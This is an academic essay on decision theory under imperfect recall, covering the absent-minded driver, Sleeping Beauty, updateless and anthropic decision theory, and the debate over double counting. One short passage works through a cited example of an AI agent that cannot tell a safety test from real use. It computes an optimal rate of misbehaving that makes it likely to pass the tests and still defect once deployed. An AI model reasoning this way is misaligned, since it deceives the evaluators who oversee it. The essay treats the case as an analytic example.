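The driver's case is unusually simple because each of the two successful pairs leads to a single plan. In general an agent may have several information sets, and there may be many plans that she would not want to leave. Call a plan an equilibrium for a decision theory and a rule for beliefs if an agent who follows the plan, and who judges by that theory and that rule, never prefers a different choice at any information set she reaches. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved two facts about these equilibria, which Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, extend to games with several players. For a single agent:

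- Every ex ante optimal plan is an equilibrium of EDT with double halving.
- Every equilibrium of EDT with double halving is an equilibrium of CDT with thirding.

Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that every optimal plan is an equilibrium of CDT with thirding.

The first fact holds because an agent's choice at an information set cannot affect whether she ever reaches it or what happens on routes that miss it. Dividing by P(I | μ) therefore rescales the expected utilities of her options without changing their order. An evidential double halver picks the option that would have looked best at the outset, given what she does at her other information sets. If her plan is already optimal, changing her choice at one information set cannot improve it.

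For the second fact, suppose a causal thirder expects to gain by acting differently at just one visit. Then making the same change at every visit with a very small probability would have raised the plan's value at the outset. An evidential double halver would have noticed this, so the plan was not an equilibrium for her either.

Neither fact holds in reverse, as a small game from Tewolde and colleagues (2023) shows. The player first chooses L, C or R. If she chooses R, she moves on to a choice between X and Y, where Y pays 1 and X pays nothing. If she chooses L, she has to choose among L, C and R again, and she cannot tell this from the first time. If she now chooses R, she again moves on to X or Y, but this time X pays 5 and Y pays nothing. She cannot tell which route brought her to X or Y, and every other sequence pays nothing. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of her choices,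 her plan is worth

U = 5lrx + ry.

| Plan | Value | CDT with thirding | EDT with double halving | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | yes | no | no |
| R, then Y | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | yes | yes | yes |

A causal thirder following the plan "C, then X" sees no gain in deviating at the first choice. If she chooses R just once, she will go on to X and get nothing, and if she chooses L just once, she will choose C next time. An evidential double halver rejects the plan because she sees that mixing L and R at every visit would be worth 5/4.

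She does accept "R, then Y". Always choosing R is best if she expects to choose Y, and choosing Y is best if she always chooses R. She would have to change both choices together to reach 5/4, but at each information set she takes her behaviour at the other as given.

This second kind of failure does not depend on absent-mindedness. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe an agent who chooses left or right twice and forgets her first choice before making the second. Two lefts pay 1, two rights pay a million, and one of each pays nothing. Going left twice is an equilibrium under both pairs, because someone who expects to go left the other time should go left now. In problems like this, where no route visits an information set twice, CDT agrees with EDT and thirding agrees with double halving. If the agent has only one information set, as the driver does, an evidential double halver accepts only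 optimal plans.

### Why CDT with thirding matches the slope

The equilibria of CDT with thirding have an exact description in terms of the plan's value at the outset. Suppose that an agent makes an action slightly more likely at every visit to an information set, by a small amount ε. Most of the effect comes from cases where this changes what she does at exactly one visit. Cases where it changes two visits have a probability of order ε², which is negligible when ε is small enough. CDT considers a change at one visit while holding the others fixed, and thirding weights each visit by the probability of reaching it. Together they give the slope of U:

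slope of U for action a at I = F(I | μ) × value of a to a causal thirder.

We can check this with the driver. Let c and e be the probabilities of continuing and exiting, and write U = c² + 4ce, treating c and e as separate variables. The slope of U is 2c + 4e with respect to c and 4c with respect to e. With c = 2/3 and e = 1/3, both slopes are 8/3. The expected number of exits he reaches is 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, and dividing 8/3 by 5/3 gives 8/5, the value he assigned to both actions on the road.

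Tewolde and colleagues (2023) use this to prove that a plan is an equilibrium of CDT with thirding if and only if it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the first-order conditions for maximising U. A plan satisfies these when no small permitted change would raise U in proportion to the size of the change. A maximum always satisfies them, but other points can too. In the game above, moving a small probability ε from C to an even mixture of L and R gains 5 × (ε/2)². This gain has no first-order term, so a causal thirder ignores it.

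The conditions can hold even at the worst plan available. If the driver's payoffs are 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for never exiting, a plan of continuing with probability p is worth 1 − p + 2p², so he should never exit. But a causal thirder who always exits would keep to that plan, which is worth 1, because continuing once would only take him to the second exit. He would also keep to the worst plan, p = 1/4, which is worth 7/8, because exiting and continuing both seem to be worth 0.8. An evidential double halver rejects both plans.

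### How hard the plans are to find

Even if evidential double halvers reject more bad plans, an agent may not be better off as one of them, because of the amount of calculation required. Any problem of choosing probabilities to maximise a polynomial can be rewritten as a decision problem for a forgetful agent, so finding the optimal plan is NP-hard. A fast general method for finding it would yield fast methods for a large class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but seem hard to find.

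Tewolde and colleagues (2024) compare this with the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. For CDT with thirding, the task is complete for a class called CLS, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. CLS contains problems that can be solved by repeated small improvements, though possibly only after an enormous number of steps. If the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit, the task for EDT with double halving is complete for PLS, a class that includes CLS and is probably larger. When moderate accuracy is enough, there is a fast method for CDT in general, but for EDT only with such a limit. An equilibrium is also easier to check under CDT, because one need only consider switching to each single action, while under EDT a mixture may be better than every single action.

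Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, tested several methods on 61 problems. A commercial program that guarantees the best plan finished only on small problems. Methods that follow the slope of U, and so search for equilibria of CDT with thirding, worked on problems with millions of decision points. In the main results, these methods found the best plan wherever the commercial program had identified it. But the paper also constructs a problem in which they all stop at a plan that is arbitrarily worse than the best one.

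Some of the 61 problems concern an AI agent that cannot tell a safety test from real use. Suppose, with numbers like those in one of the paper's examples, that the agent gets 10 for misbehaving in real use and 1 for behaving well. Before releasing it, a tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. Misbehaving in a test ends everything with a payoff of 0. An agent that behaves well with probability g can expect

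(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The agent's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which is worth about 2.43. Always misbehaving is worth only 2, yet it is an equilibrium of CDT with thirding, because passing one test would seldom help an agent that expects to fail the next.

The theories differ more when there are several players. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) shows that causal equilibria always exist, but Tewolde and colleagues (2024) give a two-player game with no evidential equilibrium.

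### What the theorems leave open

The two successful drivers behave identically but disagree about where they are. At an exit, one is 3/5 confident that it is the first exit and the other is 2/3 confident. As with Beauty's bets, we could use the theorems to determine which belief is correct only if we already knew which decision theory was correct. Even then, we would need a reason to think that the correct belief must be the one that leads to good choices.

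The theorems also concern only whether an agent who already has a plan would abandon it. They show that someone who chose the best plan in the bar need not regret it on the road, but not that someone who wakes up at the wheel with no plan, or a bad one, would find the best plan by reasoning in either way. The difference in difficulty doesn't favour one belief over the other either. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) ask whether CDT is better suited to agents with limited computing power, but a rule can be easy to calculate with and still give the wrong probability.

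The causal half of the result also covers only agents who, for all they know, might now be making one of their other decisions in the problem. In Newcomb's problem, Cooper and colleagues suggest that you should perhaps give some credence to being a simulation that the predictor is running to decide whether to fill the closed box. If so, taking only that box could cause the predictor to fill it, and even a causal reasoner might take only that box. If the predictor doesn't use a simulation, you can't be one it is running, and thirding does not help CDT.

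More radically, Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that perhaps the driver should not maximise expected value over states like "I am at the second exit" at all. In standard decision theory, the states an agent is uncertain about do not depend on what she does. But the driver can be at the second exit only if he continued at the first, and he follows the same plan at both.

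## Deciding without self-locating probabilities

The driver can avoid this difficulty by never asking which exit he has reached. He can choose the best plan in the bar and simply follow it at any exit. Updateless decision theory, which picks the policy with the highest expected value by a fixed prior, extends this approach to the other cases. When an agent may have copies, the value of a policy f is

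Σ P(w) × V(w, f),

where P(w) is the ordinary probability of world w, and V(w, f) is how good w would be if all her copies followed f. The formula contains no probability of being one copy or another. An updateless Beauty who wants as much money as possible therefore pays up to 2/3 of a pound for a coupon, the best price as judged on Sunday, whatever she thinks about halfers and thirders.

An agent who never revises her probabilities can still respond to evidence, because her policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. Suppose that everyone in the Incubator may buy, for a charity, a coupon that pays £1 on tails. In the dark, they should pay up to £2/3, as Beauty does. Exactly one person sees a black beard however the coin falls, so a policy of buying at price p after seeing one is worth ½(1 − p) − ½p, and that person should pay at most £1/2. A white beard appears only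 on tails, so its owner should pay up to the full £1. These prices match SIA's credences in tails at each stage. *Towards a New Decision Theory* has a similar example without copies. An agent predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls, and scores points for accurate probabilities. Its best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as ordinary conditioning recommends.

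In the same post, Wei Dai pictures a world as a computer program that runs the agent's decision procedure as a subroutine, perhaps several times. Every run with the same input returns the same output, so the agent chooses for all of them at once. The agent can ignore worlds that her choice doesn't affect, without setting their probabilities to zero. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a 2010 LessWrong post, puts the idea more strongly: "You're all your copies at once." On this view, Beauty can act as if it were both Monday and Tuesday until she learns what day it is.

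### From reference classes to values

Dai had been working towards this for years. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai announced the Everything mailing list in January 1998. Three years later, in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, Dai (2001) told the list that agents could avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. Most proposed classes exclude unconscious beings. Dai imagined an unconscious oracle, built to answer questions in whatever way most benefits social welfare. It could simulate all possible worlds, find every copy of itself about to answer a given question, and work out what would happen if they all gave the same answer. Dai saw no reason why conscious beings could not choose the same way.

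Jacques Mallah objected that we use decision theory to choose and anthropic reasoning to find things out. Dai replied that without a decision theory, nothing constrains how we reason, and "You might as well believe anything if it has no effect on your actions." Dai's claim seems too strong, because evidence can support a theory about the distant past even if nobody ever has a reason to act on it.

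Dai (2002), in *self-sampling assumption is incorrect*, tried to show that SSA conflicts with some reasonable preferences. In the example, four copies of a person must each guess the millionth binary digit of π. The experimenters show the true digit to copies A1 and A2 and the wrong digit to B1 and B2, and no copy knows which one it is. In one version, each correct guess wins the original person a prize, which is a stereo if the guess is A2's and a television otherwise. If all the copies trust the digit they see, the original gets a television and a stereo, while if they all distrust it, the original gets two televisions.

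Suppose you like televisions more than stereos but would rather have one of each than two televisions. By SSA, you are equally likely to be any of the four copies. Trusting the digit then seems to offer a 1/4 chance of winning a television and a 1/4 chance of winning a stereo, while distrusting it offers a 1/2 chance of winning a television. So you distrust it, and the original ends up with two televisions. Dai withdrew the claim against SSA within two weeks, suspecting that the argument had misused it. Dai was right to withdraw it, because a copy can give each identity a probability of 1/4 and still notice that the others will guess as it does. The mistake was to value each prize separately, when the value of each depends on what the other is.

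Dai's best-known statement of the link between anthropics and ethics is the September 2009 post *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher*, which turns the philosopher's advice to the physicists into a choice. Testing the two theories costs a dollar. Skipping the test and relying on T2 causes an accident that kills somebody if T1 is true. The theories are equally probable beforehand, but the decision comes up a trillion times as often if T2 is true. Always skipping the test therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

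Whether that is a good bargain is an ethical question. Someone who adds up gains and losses may accept it, while someone who thinks no number of saved dollars can make up for a death will refuse. Neither needs to decide whether T2 is a trillion times more probable. Dai concluded that updateless decision theory turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and described three ways to respond. People can adjust their ethics to fit their views about probability, do the reverse, or deny that the two should be so closely connected. Dai had gone back and forth between the first two. One commenter complained that the theory only moves the problem into an unspecified "preference".

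### Caring about worlds you have ruled out

Another commenter on *Torture vs Dust vs the Presumptuous Philosopher* did not care what happens in possible worlds other than the actual one, and saw no point in refusing to update. Dai answered with counterfactual mugging. If you expect to meet the predictor who asks for $100, you will want your future self to keep caring about the world where the coin landed the other way, because that makes you better off in expectation now. Dai admitted that people might not be able to make themselves do this.

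The objection doesn't apply to Beauty, to people in the dark in the Incubator, or to the driver choosing between plans that always bring him to an exit, because their evidence doesn't rule out any possible world. It does apply to Conitzer's white, black and grey rooms. A Beauty who wakes in a white room knows that the sequence "black, then grey" didn't occur. If she ignores that sequence and assumes she would also accept the bet in a black room, the bet looks worth taking. If she keeps counting it, the policy of accepting in both colors loses money on average, and she refuses. The updateless Beauty avoids a sure loss because she counts money she would have lost in a world she knows is not actual.

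This is an advantage for someone who judges her conduct from Sunday. But inside the white room, she can still ask why she should turn down a bet that looks good for the sake of a world that does not exist, and the only answer is that she would have wanted to on Sunday. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* describes a later post in which Dai put the disagreement in terms of axioms. Paolo Ghirardato had identified the conditions under which an agent's choices over time amount to maximising expected utility with ordinary updating. Dai pointed out that counterfactual mugging and the absent-minded driver violate one of these conditions. The two approaches diverge over that condition, but an agent who finds it compelling can keep it and accept some losses.

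### Armstrong's three principles

Armstrong reaches similar conclusions by a different method, which he calls anthropic decision theory. He starts only from what halfers and thirders agree on: the ordinary probabilities of the worlds, the agent's preferences, the fact that her copies are identical, and the usual rules for choosing when there are no copies. He then adds three principles.

Under the first principle, which he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. She might put money in escrow, make a public promise, or just resolve to be consistent. On Sunday, Beauty can commit herself to decisions on both Monday and Tuesday, because she will remember Sunday on both days. On Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self, who will have forgotten the commitment.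 This principle is enough for the original story as long as Beauty has the same preferences at every awakening.

The people in the Incubator did not exist beforehand, so they could not commit to a plan as Beauty could on Sunday. To cover their case, Armstrong assumes that outside details are irrelevant. If two problems have identical agents facing identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should choose alike, however the problems came about. Suppose that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday but still has the same preferences and knows the set-up. While she decides about a coupon, someone offers to restore her memories for a fee. She should refuse, since the memories would not help her decide. Someone created in the Incubator can therefore choose as if an earlier Beauty had made plans for her.

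Neither principle covers copies who care only about themselves. Each wants the money for herself, so their preferences differ even though they would describe them in the same words, just as two nationalists from different countries can both say "my country, right or wrong". For these copies, Armstrong adds a principle called the irrelevance of inside details. Since the copies will choose alike, the only possible outcomes are that both buy or both refuse. If two situations give each agent the same utility in each of these outcomes, and everyone knows this, the agents should choose the same way in both situations.

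### Five prices for a coupon

Suppose again that at each awakening Beauty can buy, for p pounds, a coupon that pays £1 on tails. Armstrong works out the price for five kinds of agent.

The first agent has an impersonal goal, such as promoting a religion or increasing the number of paperclips, and spends all her winnings on it. As with the Beauty who wants as much money as possible, a policy of buying at price p is worth 1 − 3p/2 to her, so she pays up to 2/3. A total altruist, who adds up everyone's wellbeing, also pays up to 2/3, because two people gain on tails. Caring about her copies as much as about herself is enough to give this result, even if she doesn't care about anyone else.

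An average altruist who counts only her copies divides the gains on tails by two. Buying then changes the average by 1 − p on tails and by −p on heads, so she values it at

½(1 − p) − ½p = 1/2 − p,

and pays at most 1/2. This assumes that she treats the Monday and Tuesday awakenings as two separate people, which is more natural in the Incubator.

The other two agents are selfish, and Armstrong finds selfishness harder to define than altruism. He names the two people whom the Incubator might create, calling them Beauty and Snow White. Both exist on tails, but only one exists on heads, with each equally likely. A "physically" selfish Beauty cares only about Beauty, so a world that contains only Snow White is worth nothing to her. A "psychologically" selfish Beauty identifies with whoever exists on heads, since that person has the same mind, but on tails she cares only about herself. The table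 shows how much buying changes each world's value from Beauty's point of view.

| World | Probability | Total altruist | Average altruist | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −p | −p | −p | −p |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −p | −p | 0 | −p |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2p | 1 − p | 1 − p | 1 − p |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

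The psychologically selfish agent has the same payoffs as the average altruist, so by the irrelevance of inside details she also pays up to 1/2. The physically selfish agent values buying at −p/4 + (1 − p)/2 = 1/2 − 3p/4. This is half the total altruist's value at every price, and halving all of an agent's utilities doesn't change her choices, so she pays up to 2/3. The factor of two does matter when motives are mixed. If an agent is partly an average altruist, any total altruism she also has carries twice the weight in moving her price towards 2/3 that an equal amount of physical selfishness would.

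Armstrong also mentions a "Sleeping Anti-Beauty", whose two copies on tails have opposite aims. Their gains cancel, so a coupon is worth nothing to her on tails and costs her p on heads, and she should not pay anything for it. Averaging her payoffs with the total altruist's gives −p on heads and 1 − p on tails, the same as for psychological selfishness.

### The people one averages over

Now suppose that the average altruist also cares about W other people, who exist however the coin lands and who don't buy coupons. Buying raises the average by 2(1 − p)/(2 + W) on tails and lowers it by p/(1 + W) on heads. Setting these equal gives her highest price:

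p = 2(1 + W)/(4 + 3W).

Beauty pays 1/2 if W is 0, 4/7 if W is 1, and about 0.664 if W is 98. Her price approaches 2/3 as W grows. When her reference class contains N moments outside the experiment, SSSA gives her a credence of (N + 2)/(3N + 4) in heads and 2(N + 1)/(3N + 4) in tails. The formula for her credence in tails is the same as the formula for her price, with N in place of W.

An updateless agent who values average wellbeing weights worlds in the same way as an agent who uses SSA or SSSA. The agent who uses SSA or SSSA forms her credences by multiplying each world's ordinary probability, P(w), by n(w)/N(w), the fraction of the reference class with her evidence. The updateless agent applies the same fraction when she values outcomes. If n(w) people with the same evidence each gain £1, the average wellbeing of all N(w) people rises by n(w)/N(w), and she multiplies this rise by P(w).

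The match therefore extends to what people do after they learn more. If an average altruist in the Incubator counts only its occupants, she pays at most 1/3 for the coupon after seeing a black beard, which is SSA's credence in tails. If she also cares about ten chimpanzees outside, she pays up to 11/23, which is SSA's credence when the reference class includes the chimpanzees. Bostrom uses separate reference classes for people in the dark and for people who have seen their beards. This corresponds to an agent who cares about both occupants in the dark but stops caring about the white-bearded one once she sees that her own beard is black. The bookmaker who made 17 cents from Bostrom's black-bearded person can make the same amount from her. The consistency principle does not protect her, because her preferences have changed.

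Armstrong compares SSA's dependence on the reference class to a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism, which is that your decisions can change when you care about a different population. This makes the choice of reference class less mysterious, because although there may be no fact about which creatures you were drawn from, people do care about some creatures and not others, and they can reasonably differ. But it doesn't make the dependence any more attractive. It is odd for the price of a coupon to depend on the number of strangers who will neither gain nor lose from it, and anyone who finds this odd has a reason to doubt that averages are what matters.

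### Agents who are not identical

The three principles assume exact copies. To extend the approach to other agents, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions two agents can jointly reach, such as "we will both choose the same thing". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both agents to make it true. In a prisoner's dilemma between identical players, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, because if both believe it, both cooperate. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming, because identical players who believe it still reason the same way and choose alike.

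An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same. She then maximises expected utility given that linking, using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. Causal decision theorists assume that each agent decides independently. This assumption can also be seen as a self-confirming linking, but it is often a worse one for everyone involved.

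For example, suppose that two Beauties share an impersonal goal, and that each has an independent 50% chance of valuing a coupon at 5p more than its face value, perhaps because she likes its color. If the price is below 66.7p or above 71.7p, they can safely assume that they will choose alike. Between those prices, this assumption would lead a Beauty who likes the color to buy and one who doesn't to refuse, so making it would not ensure that it was true. Without the assumption, each considers only her own coupon at even odds, values it at 55p at most, and refuses, so they choose alike only because they did not assume that they would.

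Armstrong doesn't claim that this extension is the only rational way to choose. When agents differ, several self-confirming linkings may exist, and each agent may prefer a different one. The agents would then need a way to divide the gains fairly, which he does not supply.

### Philosophers and doomsday coupons

Suppose theories T1 and T2 are otherwise equally probable, but there is one Presumptuous Philosopher if T1 is true and a trillion if T2 is true. According to Armstrong, a selfish philosopher will bet on T2 only at even odds, because she doesn't care what the other philosophers win. A total altruist will risk almost a trillion dollars to win one, because a trillion philosophers will win a dollar each if T2 is true and only one will lose if it is false. He thinks this is no stranger than accepting a small chance of an enormous benefit. If some philosophers are altruistic and others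 selfish, they would choose differently even if they believed their decisions were linked, so an altruist should count only the winnings of her fellow altruists.

Even odds are right only for the psychological kind of selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher cares about one particular person, who certainly exists if T2 is true but has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the philosopher who exists if T1 is true. She values a $1 ticket on T2, bought for p dollars, at

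½(1 − p) − ½ × p/(1 trillion),

so she too will bet at almost a trillion to one. Selfishness therefore removes the presumptuous bet only if the philosopher identifies with whoever exists in the smaller universe. The total altruist's bet is also just as stubborn as the original philosopher's belief, and would survive almost any experiment that favoured T1.

For Doomsday, Armstrong considers an average altruist who can have one of two free coupons, each worth £1 if it pays. One pays if event X happens, which would ensure that humanity survives and grows to a large total population L. Without X, the total will be a smaller number S. The other pays on Y, an independent event with the same probability q. A pound raises the average by 1/L in the large population and by 1/S in the small one, so the coupons are worth

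q/L for X, and q × [q/L + (1 − q)/S] for Y.

The coupon on Y is worth more, because it may pay when the population is small. If q is 1/2 and the totals are 200 trillion and 200 billion, it is worth about 500 times as much as the coupon on X. Someone who accepts the Doomsday argument would value the coupons in the same ratio, because her credence in X would be 1/1001 and her credence in Y would still be 1/2. A total altruist has no preference between them.

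Armstrong concludes that there is no reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants, and that the average altruist's choice is a "quirk" of her preferences. The calculation shows that someone can bet like a believer in Doomsday without believing in it, but not that the believer is wrong. Anyone who already thinks that birth rank is evidence about population size will see the matching bets as a coincidence between her beliefs and the altruist's values.

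Armstrong claims a further advantage when the number of observers is infinite, because his theory still works if utilities are bounded or there are only finitely many options. Bounded utilities do help, but having finitely many options may not. SIA fails if there are 2 observers with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4 and so on, because the expected number of observers is infinite. A total altruist, who bets like someone using SIA, has trouble in the same case. Her expected gain is infinite whether she gives everyone £1 or £2, so comparing the two totals doesn't tell her which is better. An average altruist expects gains of £1 and £2 and can choose easily.

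### Is it evidential decision theory in disguise?

Armstrong acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object to the principle that inside details are irrelevant, because the principle considers only outcomes in which the copies choose alike. He says that his theory resembles EDT more than CDT but has different foundations. One way to test the principle is to see which ordinary agents already obey it. The principle requires an average altruist who counts only her copies to pay the same for Beauty's coupon as a psychologically selfish agent would.

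| | Average altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, halfer | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| CDT, thirder | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT, halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| EDT, thirder | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A causal reasoner violates the principle whichever credence she has. She thinks that, on tails, her coupon alone would raise the average by only half of what she herself would gain, so she pays less as an altruist than she would if she were selfish. Evidential reasoners obey the principle here with either credence, so the objection is correct in this respect.

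But the principle also goes beyond EDT, because it requires a physically selfish agent to pay 2/3, as a total altruist would. An evidential halfer who wakes up in the Incubator knows that she exists, so she ignores any world that contains only somebody else and pays 1/2, whichever kind of selfishness she has. She would pay 2/3 only if she still counted a world in which she was never created. Armstrong's principle thus combines the evidential assumption that copies choose alike with the updateless practice of not conditioning on one's own existence.

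His defence is that all agents, including causal ones, would want others to follow the principle, so selfish agents could accept it as a kind of deal. This is persuasive for people who can make the deal in advance, but the Incubator's occupants cannot. Wanting others to follow a rule also doesn't give an agent a selfish reason to follow it. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma wants the other to cooperate, but still gains by defecting. Agents with shared goals don't need this defence, because a causal reasoner can accept the consistency principle and commit herself on Sunday to paying up to 2/3.

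### Which kind of selfish?

The most a selfish agent will pay for a bet on tails ought to reveal her credence in tails. She doesn't care about her copy's winnings, so it makes no difference whether she treats her choice as evidence about her copy's choice, and CDT and EDT both tell her to pay up to her credence. Armstrong avoids using that credence by asking which people she identifies with, but the two possible answers closely resemble the two sides of an old disagreement.

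Physical selfishness assigns zero value to the world where only Snow White exists, which affects Beauty's choice in the same way as learning that she exists and ruling that world out. The remaining worlds have weights of 1/4 for heads and 1/2 for tails, so tails has probability 2/3. Olum's argument for SIA also treats one's existence as evidence. Psychological selfishness assumes, as halfers do, that Beauty would have existed whichever way the coin landed. Armstrong notes a related problem, that it is unclear whether someone can choose from behind a veil of ignorance that hides even whether she exists.

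He thinks these problems show that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents who could change their definition of it would have a motive to do so. In his view, we should start with what a selfish person wants and infer a useful notion of personal identity from that, rather than start with a theory of identity and work out what she wants. This is consistent, but it does not help someone in the dark room who is simply selfish and has never considered whether she would have been the person created on heads.

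### What happens to the question about belief

Armstrong's paper deliberately leaves open what agents should believe, arguing that probability is the wrong tool for cases with copies. Interpreting probability as long-run frequency requires choosing whether to count Beauty's awakenings or runs of the experiment, and so does requiring credences to be calibrated. Our intuitions about who we will be don't help either, because they evolved in creatures that never had copies. He also notes that betting arguments, which usually force people to have probabilities, don't settle whether to use SSA or SIA here.

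He later softened this view. *Anthropic probabilities* says that "the question of anthropic probabilities" is really several questions, each with its own answer. For example, the proportion of awakenings that follow heads is 1/3, while the proportion of runs in which the coin lands heads is 1/2. The post argues that decision theory works well because it picks out the question that matters for the choice at hand. It also warns that the answers to some of these questions change predictably over time, because "exact copies of me" refers to different people at different times.

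This position is more plausible than dropping belief altogether, but it still makes the strength of evidence depend on what an agent wants. In the earlier example, two theories about the temperature of the cosmic microwave background have equal numbers of observers. An updateless astronomer who wants as many people as possible to hold the right theory will tell everyone who measures 2.7 kelvin to favour the theory that predicts it, by the same enormous odds as SSA. Another astronomer wants only that at least one person gets the answer right. In a large enough universe, she can achieve this by having everyone guess at random, so the measurement makes no difference to her. Most astronomers would say that the measurement supports the theory that predicts it, whichever of these outcomes they want.

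## Whether an agent's decision theory should change its anthropic credences

A causal reasoner bets well on tails if she is a thirder, and an evidential reasoner does so if she is a halfer. One could treat this as a curiosity about bets. One could also conclude that each of them ought to hold the credence that suits her way of choosing. The argument for that conclusion has five steps:

1. Only the choices that a credence leads to can justify it.
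2. Those choices should be the ones that look best ex ante.
3. An evidential reasoner who cares about her copies counts all of them when she works out what an act is worth, because she expects them to act as she does.
4. If she also uses SIA, she counts them a second time in her credences, and she then makes choices that look bad ex ante.
5. A causal reasoner counts only her own act, so she needs SIA to count her copies at all.

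If all five are right, causal reasoners should update anthropically and evidential reasoners should not. Updating anthropically means shifting credence towards worlds where your evidence is more common. If you don't do this, you only rule out worlds where nobody has your evidence, as the minimal reference class recommends.

### Counting the same copies twice

In his LessWrong post *EDT with updating double counts*, Paul Christiano gives a simple example of the fourth step. You think a mathematical statement X is 50% likely to be true. You check it on a calculator that gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, at random, and the display reads "true". Somebody offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. You would need to be about 99.9% confident to take it, but the calculator seems to justify only 99%.

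Now suppose that the universe is so large that N copies of you face this choice, each with a separate calculator, and that you care only about everyone's total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N of the copies see "true". If X is false, 0.01N of them do. An evidential reasoner expects everyone who sees "true" to bet as she does. Once she has raised her credence in X to 99%, she values accepting at

0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N,

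so she accepts. Before anyone used a calculator, the same policy was worth

½ × 0.99N × $1 − ½ × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N.

She has used the calculator's reliability twice, first to revise her credence and then to work out how many copies are betting with her. She will therefore accept odds of up to 9,801 to 1, when she should accept at most 99 to 1. If she had left X at 50%, she would have refused the bet. A causal reasoner who updates also refuses, because she values her own ticket at 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01.

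There are N copies whether or not X is true, so SIA's bias towards worlds with more observers does not cause the mistake. SSA with a broad reference class also raises the probability of X to 99% and leads to the same bet.

Leaving X at 50% is a strange remedy, however, because the evidential reasoner has to look at a highly reliable calculator and stay exactly as unsure of the answer as she was before. Christiano accepts this. He thinks updating describes part of how an evidential reasoner calculates expected utility, rather than a separate step she should take first. If "belief" means the odds at which she will bet, she does end up with a belief of 99%, but it is a result of the calculation, not an input to it.

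How badly she bets also depends on whose choices she takes hers to be evidence about. Suppose the copies who see "false" can make a matching bet that X is false, and she expects them to trust their calculators if and only if she trusts hers. Then, if she accepts, 0.99N copies win and 0.01N lose whether or not X is true, so accepting is worth −$9.01N whatever her credence in X. Expecting people with different evidence to choose alike doesn't help in every case, because it caused the problem in Conitzer's white and black rooms.

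### Believing one thing and betting another

Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) disputes the first two steps. An evidential thirder can avoid Briggs's sure loss by committing on Sunday to refuse the waking bet. A critic might object that she doesn't hold a belief if she has arranged not to act on it. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only the acts that are still available. Accepting the bet is no longer available after the commitment, so refusing it is consistent with a credence of 2/3 in tails.

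If she wakes up without having committed herself, he sees no reason for her to choose as if it were still Sunday. He compares her to someone who would promise to pay in counterfactual mugging if asked before the toss, but owes nothing if she first hears of the offer afterwards. He cites as a precedent Brian Hedden's 2015 defence of "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for you to do depends on your current state of mind, not on how well it fits with your earlier or later selves.

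The comparison with counterfactual mugging makes the reply look stronger than it is, because waking doesn't rule out either result of Beauty's coin. DiGiovanni also needs to claim that waking gives Beauty a real reason to think tails more likely than she did on Sunday. If it does, Sunday's odds are out of date. Otherwise, she has misjudged her evidence, and we can identify that mistake without a betting argument.

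DiGiovanni objects to the first step by asking whether you would give up on having reasonable beliefs if you only ever made one decision, with no bookmakers and no long run of bets. He also points out that Dutch book arguments already rely on a principle that no bet can establish, such as that plans should be consistent over time. Christiano allows simplicity to count in favour of one prior over another, and it is hard to see why similar considerations couldn't favour an updating rule.

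His most persuasive point is that beliefs should not depend on what one values. The fourth step assumes the agent cares about her copies' winnings. Suppose she cares only about her own. If she updates on the calculator's display, she will bet at up to 99 to 1, as she should. If she keeps X at 50%, she will refuse anything worse than even odds. To bet well, she would have to believe the calculator when betting for herself and ignore it when betting for charity. Similarly, someone who is 70% confident in EDT and 30% confident in CDT would presumably have to update only partially, but no other factual question is settled by one's confidence in a decision theory.

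A defender of the five steps can correctly say that the selfish agent should also follow the policy that looks best from her prior, which is to bet at up to 99 to 1. But then she bets well because she chooses updatelessly, not because her credence is 50%.

Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, also separates what to believe from how to bet. He accepts that SIA can lead people to act against plans they would have endorsed beforehand, and suggests that anyone who minds this should adopt an updateless decision theory and keep SIA for their beliefs. Suppose you can see the million dollars in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, but still think you should take only that box. Carlsmith thinks you should just take it, without trying to convince yourself that the box is opaque.

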